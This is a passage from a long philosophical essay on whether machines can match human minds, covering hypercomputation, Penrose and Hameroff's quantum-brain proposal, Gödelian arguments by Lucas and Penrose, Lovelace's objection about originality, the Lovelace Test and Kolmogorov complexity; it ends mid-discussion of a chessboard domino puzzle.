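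Suppose an engineer wants to know whether every even number greater than two is the sum of two prime numbers, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. She sends a computer along the endless path, programmed to test the even numbers in order and signal her if it finds an exception, and takes the shorter path herself. If she reaches the special point without having received a signal, she knows there is no exception, because the computer has already tested every number. She could find out in the same way whether any given Turing machine ever stops.

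Etesi and Németi argue in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* that general relativity therefore makes some forms of the Church-Turing thesis false. The region around a huge rotating black hole may have the necessary structure, and they argue that the traveller need not be destroyed when she learns the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several obstacles. A suitable black hole is probably beyond our reach and our descendants'. The endless calculation might need unlimited matter for its memory. A machine that runs for ever is also certain to break down eventually. Defenders have suggested a population of machines that reproduce and check one another's work, but these would probably need even more matter.

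Etesi and Németi distinguish between what an idealised device could compute according to one chosen theory and what a device could compute given everything we know about the actual universe. Their result concerns only the first. They also warn that a conclusion drawn from one theory may fail in a more general one. For example, classical electrodynamics implies that electrons orbiting a nucleus must radiate, but quantum mechanics does not. General relativity is also a classical theory, so their thought experiment does not show that hypercomputation is possible in principle. For that, hypercomputation would have to be consistent with all the laws of physics.

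Even if it worked, it would show little about thinking. It would be a counterexample to the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, but the engineer's brain doesn't use a black hole to think. She would learn the answer from whether a signal reached her. A program that imitated her brain would receive the same input and could draw the same conclusion.

### Penrose and Hameroff's proposal

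The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed a physical process in the brain that no computer could simulate. Penrose concluded that such a process must exist from an argument based on Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. He looked for it in the part of quantum theory that he thinks is incomplete. In the standard theory, a superposition collapses into one of its possible outcomes when someone measures it. The theory gives the probability of each outcome but treats the choice between them as random. Penrose believes that gravity causes collapse even when nobody makes a measurement, and that a future theory will show the choice of outcome to be uncomputable rather than random.

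According to Penrose, a superposition collapses after a time of roughly ħ/E, where ħ is a very small constant of quantum theory and E is an energy that depends on how differently matter is arranged in the superposed states. A larger difference makes the collapse happen sooner. Hameroff suggested that these collapses happen in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes that help give cells their structure. In their joint theory, superpositions build up across the proteins in many microtubules and then collapse together, and these collapses influence how nerve cells fire.

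The physicist Max Tegmark argued in 2000 that the superpositions would not last long enough to affect thinking. When a particle in a superposition interacts with its surroundings, the relationship between the alternatives spreads into the environment, and the system soon behaves as though it were in just one state. Tegmark estimated that this process, called decoherence, would take about a ten-trillionth of a second (10⁻¹³ seconds) in microtubules, and as little as 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a nerve cell in a superposition of firing and not firing. The brain processes involved in thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. By his estimates, even the longest-lasting superposition would disappear ten billion times too quickly to affect them.

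Hameroff replied in 2002 with the physicists Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński. They said that Tegmark had modelled a disturbance moving along the microtubule, whereas Penrose and Hameroff had proposed proteins in a superposition of shapes. After correcting for this and for some of his electrical assumptions, they calculated that the superposition would last between a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a second. This is at least a hundred million times longer than Tegmark's estimate, but still at least ten times shorter than the fastest process he considered. They argued that ordered water and gel around the microtubules might protect the superpositions for longer. Tegmark's figures therefore depend heavily on his model, but Penrose and Hameroff's supporters still have to show that such protection exists in living cells.

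In 2024 a team led by the neuroscientist Michael Wiest gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and found that the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Wiest argued in 2025 that results like this support the quantum theory. They suggest that the anaesthetic may act partly through microtubules. But the team did not measure any quantum state, and a drug could affect microtubules in many ways that don't involve superposition.

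Even direct evidence of long-lasting superpositions in neurons would not show that the brain does something uncomputable, because an ordinary computer can simulate those superpositions, if only very slowly. Penrose's proposal also requires that gravity cause them to collapse, and that the outcomes depart from any probabilities a computer could calculate. If the outcomes looked random and followed the usual probabilities, a computer with a source of random numbers would do just as well. Nobody has yet written down the theory that would contain the uncomputable part of his proposal, the part that bears on the universality argument.

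### What would refute the premise

The claim that everything the brain does is computable is a conjecture that fits known physics. Nobody has proved it or established it by observing brains. Copeland regards it as an open question whether a completed neuroscience will need functions that no mechanical method can calculate.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a modest version of the physical Church-Turing thesis is plausible, mainly because every computing device that people have built or are building computes only what a Turing machine can. But the modest version covers only processes that somebody could use as a computer, by choosing the input, reading the output and repeating the calculation. A process in the brain could influence what an engineer thinks of next without meeting any of these conditions, so the success of the modest version is only indirect evidence about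 brains. The case for the premise also depends on the effects of noise, and on the critics' proposals needing either infinite precision or physical conditions that nobody has found in a brain.

No record of a person's behaviour could by itself refute the premise that everything the brain does is computable, because any such record is finite and so some lookup table would match it. If somebody claimed to know whether any given Turing machine would ever stop, and was right about thousands of newly chosen machines, we would have good reason to investigate. But she might be using a computable method that happened to work for all the machines we had chosen.

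Scientists would refute the premise if they established a physical law whose predictions, including its probabilities, no Turing machine could approximate, and showed that its effects in nerve cells are large enough to change what people say and do. Physicists could test the law outside the brain, and neuroscientists could then block the process it describes in the brain and see whether thinking changed. If it did, a digital computer might be unable to do everything a brain does, but engineers might still be able to build a different kind of machine that used the same process.

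## Does Gödel's theorem show that people can do what computers cannot?

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved the theorem that led Penrose to look for an uncomputable process in the brain. He showed that no fixed, consistent set of rules for proving things about whole numbers can prove every truth about them. Thirty years later the British philosopher John Lucas argued that people can always see a truth that the rules cannot prove, so no machine can do everything a mind does. If he was right, the calculator argument and the physics argument each have a false premise, and we can know this without examining the brain.

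### A sentence about its own unprovability

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The rules are so exact that a machine can check any proof. Peano arithmetic, a standard system for whole numbers, covers adding, multiplying and reasoning step by step from each number to the next. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. An inconsistent system is useless because, in ordinary logic, it can prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

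Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that for any consistent formal system F that includes Peano arithmetic, there is a true statement about whole numbers that F cannot prove.

Gödel found the statement by giving every formula and every proof in F a number, much as Turing later did with machine tables. A machine can then check whether proof number y proves formula number x by calculating with the two numbers. Statements about what F can prove thus become statements about whole numbers, which F can express.

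He also needed a statement that refers to itself. Consider this formula, which has two blanks:

*If you write the number \_\_ in the blanks of formula number \_\_, the result has no proof in F.*

Suppose this is formula number 500 (the real number would be enormous). Writing 500 in both blanks gives:

*If you write the number 500 in the blanks of formula number 500, the result has no proof in F.*

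But formula 500 with 500 in its blanks is the statement we just wrote, so the statement means that it has no proof in F. Logicians call it the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F).

Suppose F proved G(F). A machine could check the proof, and F could reproduce that check as a calculation, so F would also prove that G(F) has a proof in F. But G(F) means that G(F) has no proof in F, so F would have proved a contradiction. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). That is what G(F) means, so G(F) is then true.

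G(F) amounts to the claim that a Turing machine that searches all the proofs in F for a proof of G(F) never stops. Penrose (1996) uses the term "P-sentence" for any claim that a particular Turing machine never stops. The claim about sums of two primes that the engineer's computer tested on its endless path is also a P-sentence.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasoned roughly as follows:

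1. Suppose that some machine can do everything a person's mind can do. It can then produce, as true, every statement of arithmetic that the person can prove.
2. The machine has a finite number of starting assumptions and kinds of operation. We can write these down as the axioms and rules of a formal system, F, whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
3. F cannot prove G(F), so the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
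4. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. Therefore the person can do something that the machine cannot.

Lucas compared this to a game. His opponent, who thinks the mind is a machine, goes first and has to name a definite machine. Lucas then points to its Gödel sentence. The opponent may add that sentence to the axioms, but this produces a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Even a machine that adds Gödel sentences without end is following a finite rule, so it still corresponds to a formal system with a Gödel sentence of its own.

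Lucas accepted that a machine could imitate any particular piece of human behaviour. He denied only that one machine could imitate all of it, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others. His argument therefore does not affect the argument from finiteness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher D. Boyer objected in 1983 that a person's output is finite, so a machine could store it. Lucas replied that the issue is what a living person could do, not what they will have done by the time they die. But the table in the finiteness argument also covers what they could do, so Lucas's reply could work only for an idealised person with unlimited time.

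### Why consistency matters

The weak step is the claim that a person can see that G(F) is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*. If F is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including G(F), so G(F) is false. Anyone who wants to assert G(F) must first know that F is consistent.

The machine can prove just as much. The logician Feferman (1995) explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that Peano arithmetic is strong enough to prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G(F)", so F can prove it too. But a consistent F cannot prove that F is consistent, because it could then combine the two statements to prove G(F). This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

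People often have good grounds for thinking that a particular system is consistent. For example, the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using methods from outside it. But Lucas's argument requires a person to judge a system that contains every method of proof the person has, so the person has no outside methods to use. The system might also be as complicated as a brain. The philosopher Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sees no reason to believe we could recognise such a system as consistent if somebody showed it to us.

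Lucas admitted that there is no absolute proof of consistency, but argued that it is still reasonable for people to assert their own consistency. He said that we contradict ourselves but withdraw contradictions as mistakes, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also argued that we have to assume we are consistent to think at all. These are good reasons to expect that we will correct the contradictions we find, but they do not show that there are no hidden ones. Lucas himself mentioned that the common-sense principles about sets turned out to be inconsistent.

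In 1950, Turing distinguished errors of functioning, which are faults in the machinery, from errors of conclusion, which are false statements in the output. A computer that simulated a mathematician could work perfectly and still print a false theorem, because the mathematician would have believed it. If the computer's statements contradicted one another, Gödel's theorem would not apply to them, no matter how exactly the program followed its rules.

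The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that accepts unproved statements provisionally and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that it would still be following rules, so Gödel's method would still find a truth it could not assert. Lucas's reply does not hold for every self-correcting machine. Suppose a program asserts of each Turing machine that it will never stop. The program runs all the machines in turn, a little at a time, and withdraws its assertion about any machine that stops. It eventually withdraws every false assertion and never withdraws a true one, so in the long run it is right about every P-sentence, including the Gödel sentence of every consistent system. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because no machine can list exactly the assertions the program will never withdraw.

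This program does mathematics poorly, since it makes assertions without reasons and has no way to identify which of them are safe. But it shows that a machine can escape Lucas's argument by being fallible. To show that people are different, Lucas would have to show that they can be certain of their Gödel sentences, not just right about them.

### Turing, Benacerraf and Gödel

Turing had already answered a version of this argument, which he called the mathematical objection. He imagined asking a computer whether another machine would ever answer "Yes" to any question. If the other machine is related to the computer in a certain way, the computer will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing replied that people had only stated, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that we can't outdo all machines at once in this way,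 only one at a time.

Lucas answered that the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, so a single difference is enough. This is fair, because the universality argument requires one program that matches a person in everything. But it does not answer Turing's main point. Lucas has to do something that the particular machine supposed to be equivalent to him cannot, and he has not shown that he can.

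The philosopher C. Whiteley illustrated this in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude that the other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, objected in 1967 that we can see the truth of a Gödel sentence only for a system we understand well, and that a system that matched a human mind might be far too complex for this. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought we can conclude at most that either no formal system captures all human ability in arithmetic, or people cannot understand the specification of any system that does. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him work out the Gödel sentence. They could, because writing out G(F) from a full description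 of F is mechanical, but this would not tell him whether F was consistent.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel had similarly concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are "absolutely unsolvable" diophantine problems. Diophantine problems are about whole-number solutions to equations such as x² = 2y² + 1. If a consistent system F captured everything that people could ever prove, nobody could ever prove G(F), although it would be true. Mathematicians can translate G(F) into a statement about the whole-number solutions of an equation, so people could never solve that diophantine problem.

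The theorem does not show which alternative is correct. Lucas thought Gödel clearly believed the first, but Gödel had no proof of it. Penrose notes that Gödel seemed unable to rule out a "theorem-proving machine" equivalent to human mathematical understanding. We might even find such a machine through experience, without being able to see that everything it proved was true.

### Penrose's revised argument

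In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose first argued for the cautious conclusion that mathematicians are not using any procedure that they could know to be sound. A procedure is sound if everything it proves is true. Chalmers agrees, but points out that mathematicians might be using a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound.

Penrose thinks this very unlikely, because we would surely find the basic axioms and rules of our own reasoning obviously correct. He also doubts that natural selection would have produced a procedure capable of advanced mathematics, which was of no use to our remote ancestors. Chalmers replies that the procedure need not look like a set of axioms and rules. It might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. A logician could convert this into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated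 as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid. Penrose suggests that evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding, but it could have done so whether or not that capacity is computable.

The book also contains a more original argument, which most reviewers overlooked. In the version that Penrose gave in 1996, F stands for all the methods of proof available in principle to people, and a mathematician reasons like this:

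1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F contains exactly my methods of proof.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′, which is F together with the statement "I am F", is sound as well.
3. Therefore G(F′) is true.
4. I have worked this out by my own methods from the assumption that I am F. F′ contains those methods and that assumption, so F′ should be able to prove G(F′).
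5. But no sound system can prove its own Gödel sentence. Therefore I am not F.

The mathematician can conclude that F is sound without inspecting it, because she assumes that she is F and is confident in her own methods. Chalmers considers this version free of the obvious flaws in the earlier ones. He attributes the contradiction to her certainty that her methods are sound, and shows that a similar certainty leads to a contradiction even for someone who is not a computer.

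A reasoner who is certain that she never believes a contradiction, whether she is a person or a computer, will contradict herself if she reasons as follows about the sentence S, "I do not believe S". She reasons that if she believed S, she would also believe that she believed it. But S means that she doesn't, so she would believe a contradiction. She is certain that she never does that, so she concludes that she does not believe S. This is what S means, so she now believes S and has contradicted herself.

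Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if we consider only beliefs about P-sentences, since S is not one. He described an imaginary reasoner that asserts every true P-sentence and no false ones. It can believe in its own soundness without contradiction, but it is not a computer, because it can tell whether any given Turing machine will ever stop.

This shows that a limited kind of self-trust can be consistent, but it does not show that people are like the imaginary reasoner. The mathematician uses the soundness of her methods as a premise when she derives G(F′). By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent computer with a correct description of its own program can use its own soundness in that way. If people can do so without ever going wrong, they are not computers. But Lucas's critics had already questioned whether people have this ability.

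Feferman found many technical errors in the book, including a confusion between ordinary consistency and a stronger condition called omega-consistency. Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman did not think that the errors alone undermined the argument. Feferman found it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen his view. So people can reject the argument without believing that minds are computers.

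Other critics pointed out that mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error until 1890. Penrose answered that such errors can be corrected, and that he was concerned with what people can in principle perceive by an ideal standard of proof. But even if no program could meet that standard, a program might still match real mathematicians, who do not meet it either. Penrose asked how people could strive towards an uncomputable ideal if they were only computers. The program that withdraws its false assertions about Turing machines similarly gets closer to an uncomputable set of answers by correcting its mistakes.

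### A recent claim about infinite memory

Muraleedharan (2022) argues in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind* that people can answer a question that Turing machines cannot: "Is your memory infinite?" A computer with finite memory can answer by marking every square of its tape and counting the marks. A Turing machine using this method would never finish. A program that simply printed "Yes" would be right on a Turing machine, but Muraleedharan rejects it because it would be wrong on a finite computer. The mathematician who defined the Turing machine, however, knows that its tape is infinite.

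The mathematician knows this only because she has the definition. A program given the same definition as data could find the answer there too. A person who had to find out by walking along the tape would never finish either. The question about any one machine is also computable in Turing's sense, because the right answer is either "yes" or "no", and some program prints it.

Muraleedharan also proposes a way for people to help solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program stops, a person would predict how much memory is enough to run it, and a computer with that much memory would run it. He argues that the prediction will be large enough with probability 1, because almost all whole numbers are larger than any given one. This assumes that the person is equally likely to choose any whole number, which is impossible, since infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. However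 the person chooses, there is some number that they have less than a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding, and some programs that stop need more memory than that.

His third argument is that people can act in uncountably many possible environments, meaning too many to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Turing machines can print only countably many endless sequences of actions, so he concludes that no robot controlled by one could cope with every environment. But a single short program can produce uncountably many sequences of actions if the robot responds to what it senses. For example, a robot that turns left whenever it senses a 0 and right whenever it senses a 1 will make a different endless series of turns for every endless series of 0s and 1s.

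Finally, Muraleedharan claims that a device printing the results of random quantum measurements can compute more than a Turing machine. But the device is no more useful for answering questions than the counter that records radioactive decays.

### What the theorem establishes

Gödel's theorem applies to anyone or anything that uses a fixed, consistent set of mechanical rules for proving statements about whole numbers. A clerk who follows the rules of F with pencil and paper cannot prove G(F), and neither can a computer that follows them. In a review of Penrose's book, quoted in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006), Daryl McCullough concluded that the limit is on our ability to reason about our own reasoning, not on what computers can do compared with people.

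Mathematicians do not have to keep to one system. If they trust F, they can add the statement that F is consistent as a new axiom, then do the same for the new system, and so on. They can continue even after infinitely many additions, because the combined system can also be extended. According to Feferman, Turing proved in 1939 that every true P-sentence can be proved in some extension of this kind. But no mechanical procedure can work through all the legitimate extensions. If people could always recognise which extensions were legitimate, they could do something that no Turing machine can. Neither Gödel's theorem nor the history of mathematics shows that people can always recognise them.

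## Can a machine that follows its program originate anything?

An objection older than the one from Gödel's theorem is that a machine's products, however true or useful, come from whoever wrote its instructions. Ada Lovelace raised it in 1843, in her notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine. She wrote that the Engine could not originate anything, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

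She still thought the Engine could tell us things we did not already know. In the same notes, she wrote that it could work out a formula nobody had worked out before, provided that somebody knew the series of operations. One of her examples was a set of about 295 numbers that describe irregularities in the moon's motion. Astronomers' published values agreed exactly for only 101 of them, and she expected the Engine to eliminate errors of calculation. But people would have to supply the method, because the Engine could not anticipate mathematical truths by itself.

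### Turing's replies

In 1950 Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark did not rule out a machine that thinks for itself. She had seen no evidence of such a machine and had no obligation to claim everything that could be claimed. Turing then considered two stronger versions of the objection.

One objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that people cannot be certain that their own original work did not come from what they were taught or from following well-known general principles. Critics therefore need a standard of originality that people meet and machines cannot, though Turing's reply does not show that machines are original.

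The other version is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought people who denied this assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, there would be no point in working out the consequences of a set of axioms.

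Turing also argued that machines could learn. A programmer doing an ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at each moment, but the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Turing therefore found it strange to say that such a machine could do only what we know how to order it to do.

### Surprise and originality

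In *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, the law and ethics professor Delacroix finds it peculiar that Turing replaced a question about originating with one about surprise. A rainbow can surprise people without originating anything. Her main example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In 2016 it played a move now known as move 37. No expert had anticipated the move's value, and it made experts reconsider their understanding of the game.

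Delacroix nevertheless denies that the move was original, because it was one of the many moves the rules allow. She thinks finding it required only "operational" autonomy, which a pupil who has mastered long division also has, and that originating something requires creative autonomy. In a longer essay, *Can computers surprise us?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021), she describes creative autonomy as the ability to question and change rules or conventions while remaining intelligible to the people who share them.

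She is right that surprise is a poor substitute for originality, but a move can be original even if the rules allow it. The rules of logic allow every step of a valid proof, yet mathematicians call some proofs original. If originating something required changing the rules, most inventors would originate nothing, including an engineer who designs a better valve by familiar methods. Creative autonomy is better understood as one of the more demanding things people do. The universality argument has to cover it, but invention doesn't always require it.

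The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues were harsher about Turing's reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they called it "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, because computers surprise us only when we are careless or not clever enough, or when the hardware fails. *The Lovelace Test Responds*, by the blogger tra38 (2015), quotes their example of a robot on a car assembly line that, because of a fault, attaches a spare tyre to a bumper. Some designers see the result as the beginning of a new kind of car, but Bringsjord and his colleagues say nobody would credit the robot with originating it.

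tra38 asks who should get the credit instead, since the designers did not have the idea and the programmers merely made a mistake. The designers seem to deserve most of it, because they saw that the accident was worth keeping. The robot would have done exactly the same if the result had been scrap. But a human worker who made the same mistake without noticing would deserve no more credit than the robot. The example shows that originating something involves recognising its value as well as producing it, which leaves open whether a program could do the recognising.

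### Determined but not foreseen

A program and its input can determine a result that the programmer does not foresee. Turing gave the example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A programmer can describe this number and have a computer try 51, then 52, and so on, without knowing that it will stop at 81 (8 + 1 = 9, and 9 × 9 = 81).

Turing had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that, given one sixteen-figure number, produced another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried. He could have worked out an output himself only by carrying out the program's instructions by hand. More generally, his 1936 result about machines that print for ever implies that no mechanical method can predict, for every program, what it will eventually do.

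If being determined by a program ruled out originality, being determined by the laws of physics presumably would too. In a deterministic universe, the engineer's valve would follow from the state of the world before she was born. If the universe has real chance events instead, a computer could use them as input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes both points and compares the constraints a program places on a machine with those that biology and genes place on a person.

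A critic can reply that a program has an author and the laws of physics, as far as we know, do not. Having an author matters when the author has put the solution into the program, as with a program that prints a stored proof, but much less when the author could not have written the solution down. Lovelace's objection is therefore correct about some programs, but the fact that all programs follow instructions doesn't make it correct about all of them.

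### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned the objection into a test. They thought that Turing's imitation game encouraged programmers to build systems that trick people, and proposed to look instead at whether a system's designer can account for its output. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, states the conditions. A machine designed by a person, H, passes if:

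1. The machine produces some output.
2. It produced the output by a process that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. Neither H nor anyone with H's knowledge and resources can explain how the machine produced the output.

The third condition requires more than surprise, because a programmer who did not expect a result may still be able to explain it afterwards. Marks, who defends the test, agrees in *Machines with Minds?* that programs sometimes surprise him, but says that their answers always result from their programming.

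Riedl reports the criticism that no machine can pass the Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build the machine could also, given enough time, explain what it did. Even if the machine had learned from data, they could work out which data led to the output.

Whether this is right depends on what counts as an explanation. If a complete record of the machine's steps is enough, no properly working digital computer can pass, so we learn nothing about a particular machine when it fails. If H has to give an account that a person could understand, a complicated enough program might pass by printing unintelligible rubbish, since none of the conditions requires the output to be valuable.

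The test also makes originality depend on what the designer knows. A machine could pass on Monday and fail on Friday without having changed, because H had spent the week studying it. We don't judge people this way, since the valve would still be the engineer's invention even if a neuroscientist explained exactly how she had arrived at it.

Riedl's replacement drops the condition about explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story, and a set of requirements. His example is a love story in which aliens kidnap the young man, and his girlfriend and a talking cat save the world. The machine passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the work meets the requirements. A referee rules out requests unrealistic for an average person. Evaluators keep adding requirements until the machine fails, and the average number it reaches gives a score for comparing machines.

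This version is usable but measures something more modest. The work only has to be as good as what an average unskilled person could produce, and Riedl leaves out aesthetic judgement. The evaluator also decides what to ask for, whereas inventors often have to find the problem themselves.

### Listing every theorem

Turing's 1936 machine that works through proofs by brute force can produce theorems nobody has thought of. A simple program can do the same for any formal system F. It writes out every string of one symbol, then every string of two symbols, and so on. Whenever a string is a valid proof in F, the program prints the proof's last line as a theorem.

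Given enough time, the program will print every theorem of F, including some that mathematicians won't prove for another thousand years and others that no mathematician will ever consider. People only have to give it the axioms, the rules and the instruction to list strings in order.

The program originates theorems in a weak sense, because they are new to it and its programmer did not supply them. But this is unlike mathematics, because the program treats 0 = 0, 1 = 1 and 2 = 2 no differently from a theorem that would make a mathematician famous. Lovelace might reasonably have said that it still did not *anticipate* any truths, since it does not rank statements by how likely or important they are.

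Many philosophers would deny that the machine's method is creative, whatever it finds. Duede (2025), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, distinguishes creative approaches from creative results and reports general agreement that an approach is not creative if it depends mainly on guessing, luck, a random process or brute force. He compares ways of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The mathematician Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, making 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. A computer can reach the same total by adding the numbers one at a time, without using any pattern.

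The universality argument requires only that the computer's result match a person's. Someone who thinks an invention also needs a creative approach will want the program to find the pairing. Finding the pairing is also information processing, so the argument applies to it too.

### Choosing what to keep

The proof-listing program has no way to select. Turing noted that a reasoner usually has a very large number of permitted next steps, and that choosing among them makes the difference "between a brilliant and a footling reasoner". A program that chose well would examine promising proofs early and skip most of the others. It would also need some way to judge which results are worth keeping.

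Part of this test is easy for proofs. If somebody asks for a proof of a statement T, the program can stop when it finds a valid proof whose last line is T. It can check the proof mechanically, even if nobody has seen that proof before. But checking does not show which theorems are worth proving. In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, the mathematician Asvin G. (2026) imagines a computer producing a correct 10,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof contains no reusable idea and gives no insight into why the hypothesis is true. He says that whether this is mathematics depends on what we want mathematics to do.

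Devices are harder to test. A program could list every possible drawing of a valve up to some size and level of detail, but it can't determine by logic alone which valves will leak. It would need an accurate simulation of the metal and the fluid, or somebody would have to build the valves and try them. Even then, a valve that doesn't leak in the workshop may corrode within a year or cost too much to make.

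Poems and stories are even harder to judge, because their value depends on how people respond to them. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's ratings of short stories with automatic scores and with the judgements of large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. The automatic scores barely correlated with any of the eleven qualities that people rated. The language models favoured their own output, and their judgements did not agree with the most subjective human ratings. These results count against using such scores to select stories without human help. They leave open whether a program could judge stories as people do, because a reader's judgement is itself information processing.

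Knowing what would count as a good valve is different from designing one, and customers who know exactly what they want often still have to hire an engineer. Similarly, someone has to give the program its test of value, and a critic may credit that person with the invention, but supplying the test is not the same as producing a design that passes it.

### How much information can a program add?

The idea that a computer can only give back what somebody put in has a mathematical version. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. We measure length in binary digits, or bits, and fix the programming language in advance. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because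 there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

Suppose that a deterministic program p, given the input d, prints x and stops. Then

K(x) ≤ length of p + length of d + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on p, d or x. The proof is short. The instruction "run p on d", followed by p and d, is itself a program that prints x, so the shortest program for x cannot be longer than that. (We have to write p and d so that it is clear where each one ends.) A 10,000-bit program with no input therefore cannot print a typical record of a million coin tosses and then stop.

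This is consistent with the short program that lists every theorem, including extremely complex ones, because a list can be simpler than the items on it. A short program can print all the strings of a million bits in order, even though most of those strings have no short program of their own. To make it print just one of them and stop, somebody would have to add that string's position in the list, which usually takes about as many bits to write as the string itself.

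A program can pick an item from a list by testing each one, without being given the item's position. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and Andrew Wiles's proof fills more than a hundred pages. A short program could list proofs and stop at the first one that proves the theorem, so that proof would have low Kolmogorov complexity, however long it was. The limit on the complexity of a program's output therefore still allows a small program to produce results that took mathematicians more than three centuries.

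Asvin G. explains why a calculation can still teach us something in such cases. By the standard measure of information, which the engineer Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, processing data in a fixed way cannot add information about the data. But if a mathematician checks a special case of a conjecture and the result raises her confidence in the conjecture from 50% to 95%, she has learned a great deal, even though the answer was fixed from the start. Asvin G. adds that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure whether a concept opens up new questions.

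A program can exceed the limit set by its own length if it receives information from outside. Text, measurements and replies from users all supply such information. The amount depends on the channel. Turing pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil cannot receive more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He remarked that a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would end up very sore.

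Random numbers also raise the limit, because a thousand coin tosses add about a thousand bits. On their own they add only noise, but they can be useful when combined with selection. Turing recommended a random element for learning machines, partly because a systematic search may first have to work through an enormous block of possibilities that contains no solution. He noted that evolution also searches at random.

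The same limit applies to people if the physics argument is correct. The complexity of everything the engineer will ever write is at most the combined complexity of her brain at birth, her sensory input and any chance events that affect her, plus a constant for the laws of physics. Turing quoted estimates of the brain's storage from ten billion to a million billion bits. A computer with a program of that size and the same input would have the same limit. The limit would separate people from programs only if people had some uncomputable source of information, and critics would have to show separately that they do.

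### Combining, exploring and transforming

Duede summarises Boden's three kinds of creativity. *Combinational* creativity puts existing ideas together, *exploratory* creativity extends an existing framework of ideas, and *transformational* creativity radically alters the framework.

The girl who compared sleep to knitting combined two familiar ideas. A program can easily do the same. Ten thousand ideas make about 50 million pairs, which a computer could list in moments, but almost all of them would be worthless. Move 37 looks like exploration, because AlphaGo found it within the existing rules of Go. Mathematicians transformed geometry when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and studied the geometries that resulted.

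Transformation seems the hardest kind for a machine, since a program can never break its own rules. Turing asked a similar question about learning: how can a machine's rules change if they already describe everything it will ever do? He answered that the rules that change are less sweeping ones, and drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The Constitution can stay the same while Congress passes and repeals laws under it. On a universal machine, the basic table can likewise stay fixed while a program rewrites other programs held as data. Similarly, the engineer's brain cells obey the same laws of physics before and after she gives up a mistaken theory of why valves crack.

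### Making a new concept

Asvin G. describes more precisely what changing a framework might involve. He distinguishes searching within a fixed vocabulary from adding to it, and illustrates the difference with a puzzle about a chessboard missing two diagonally opposite corner squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain.

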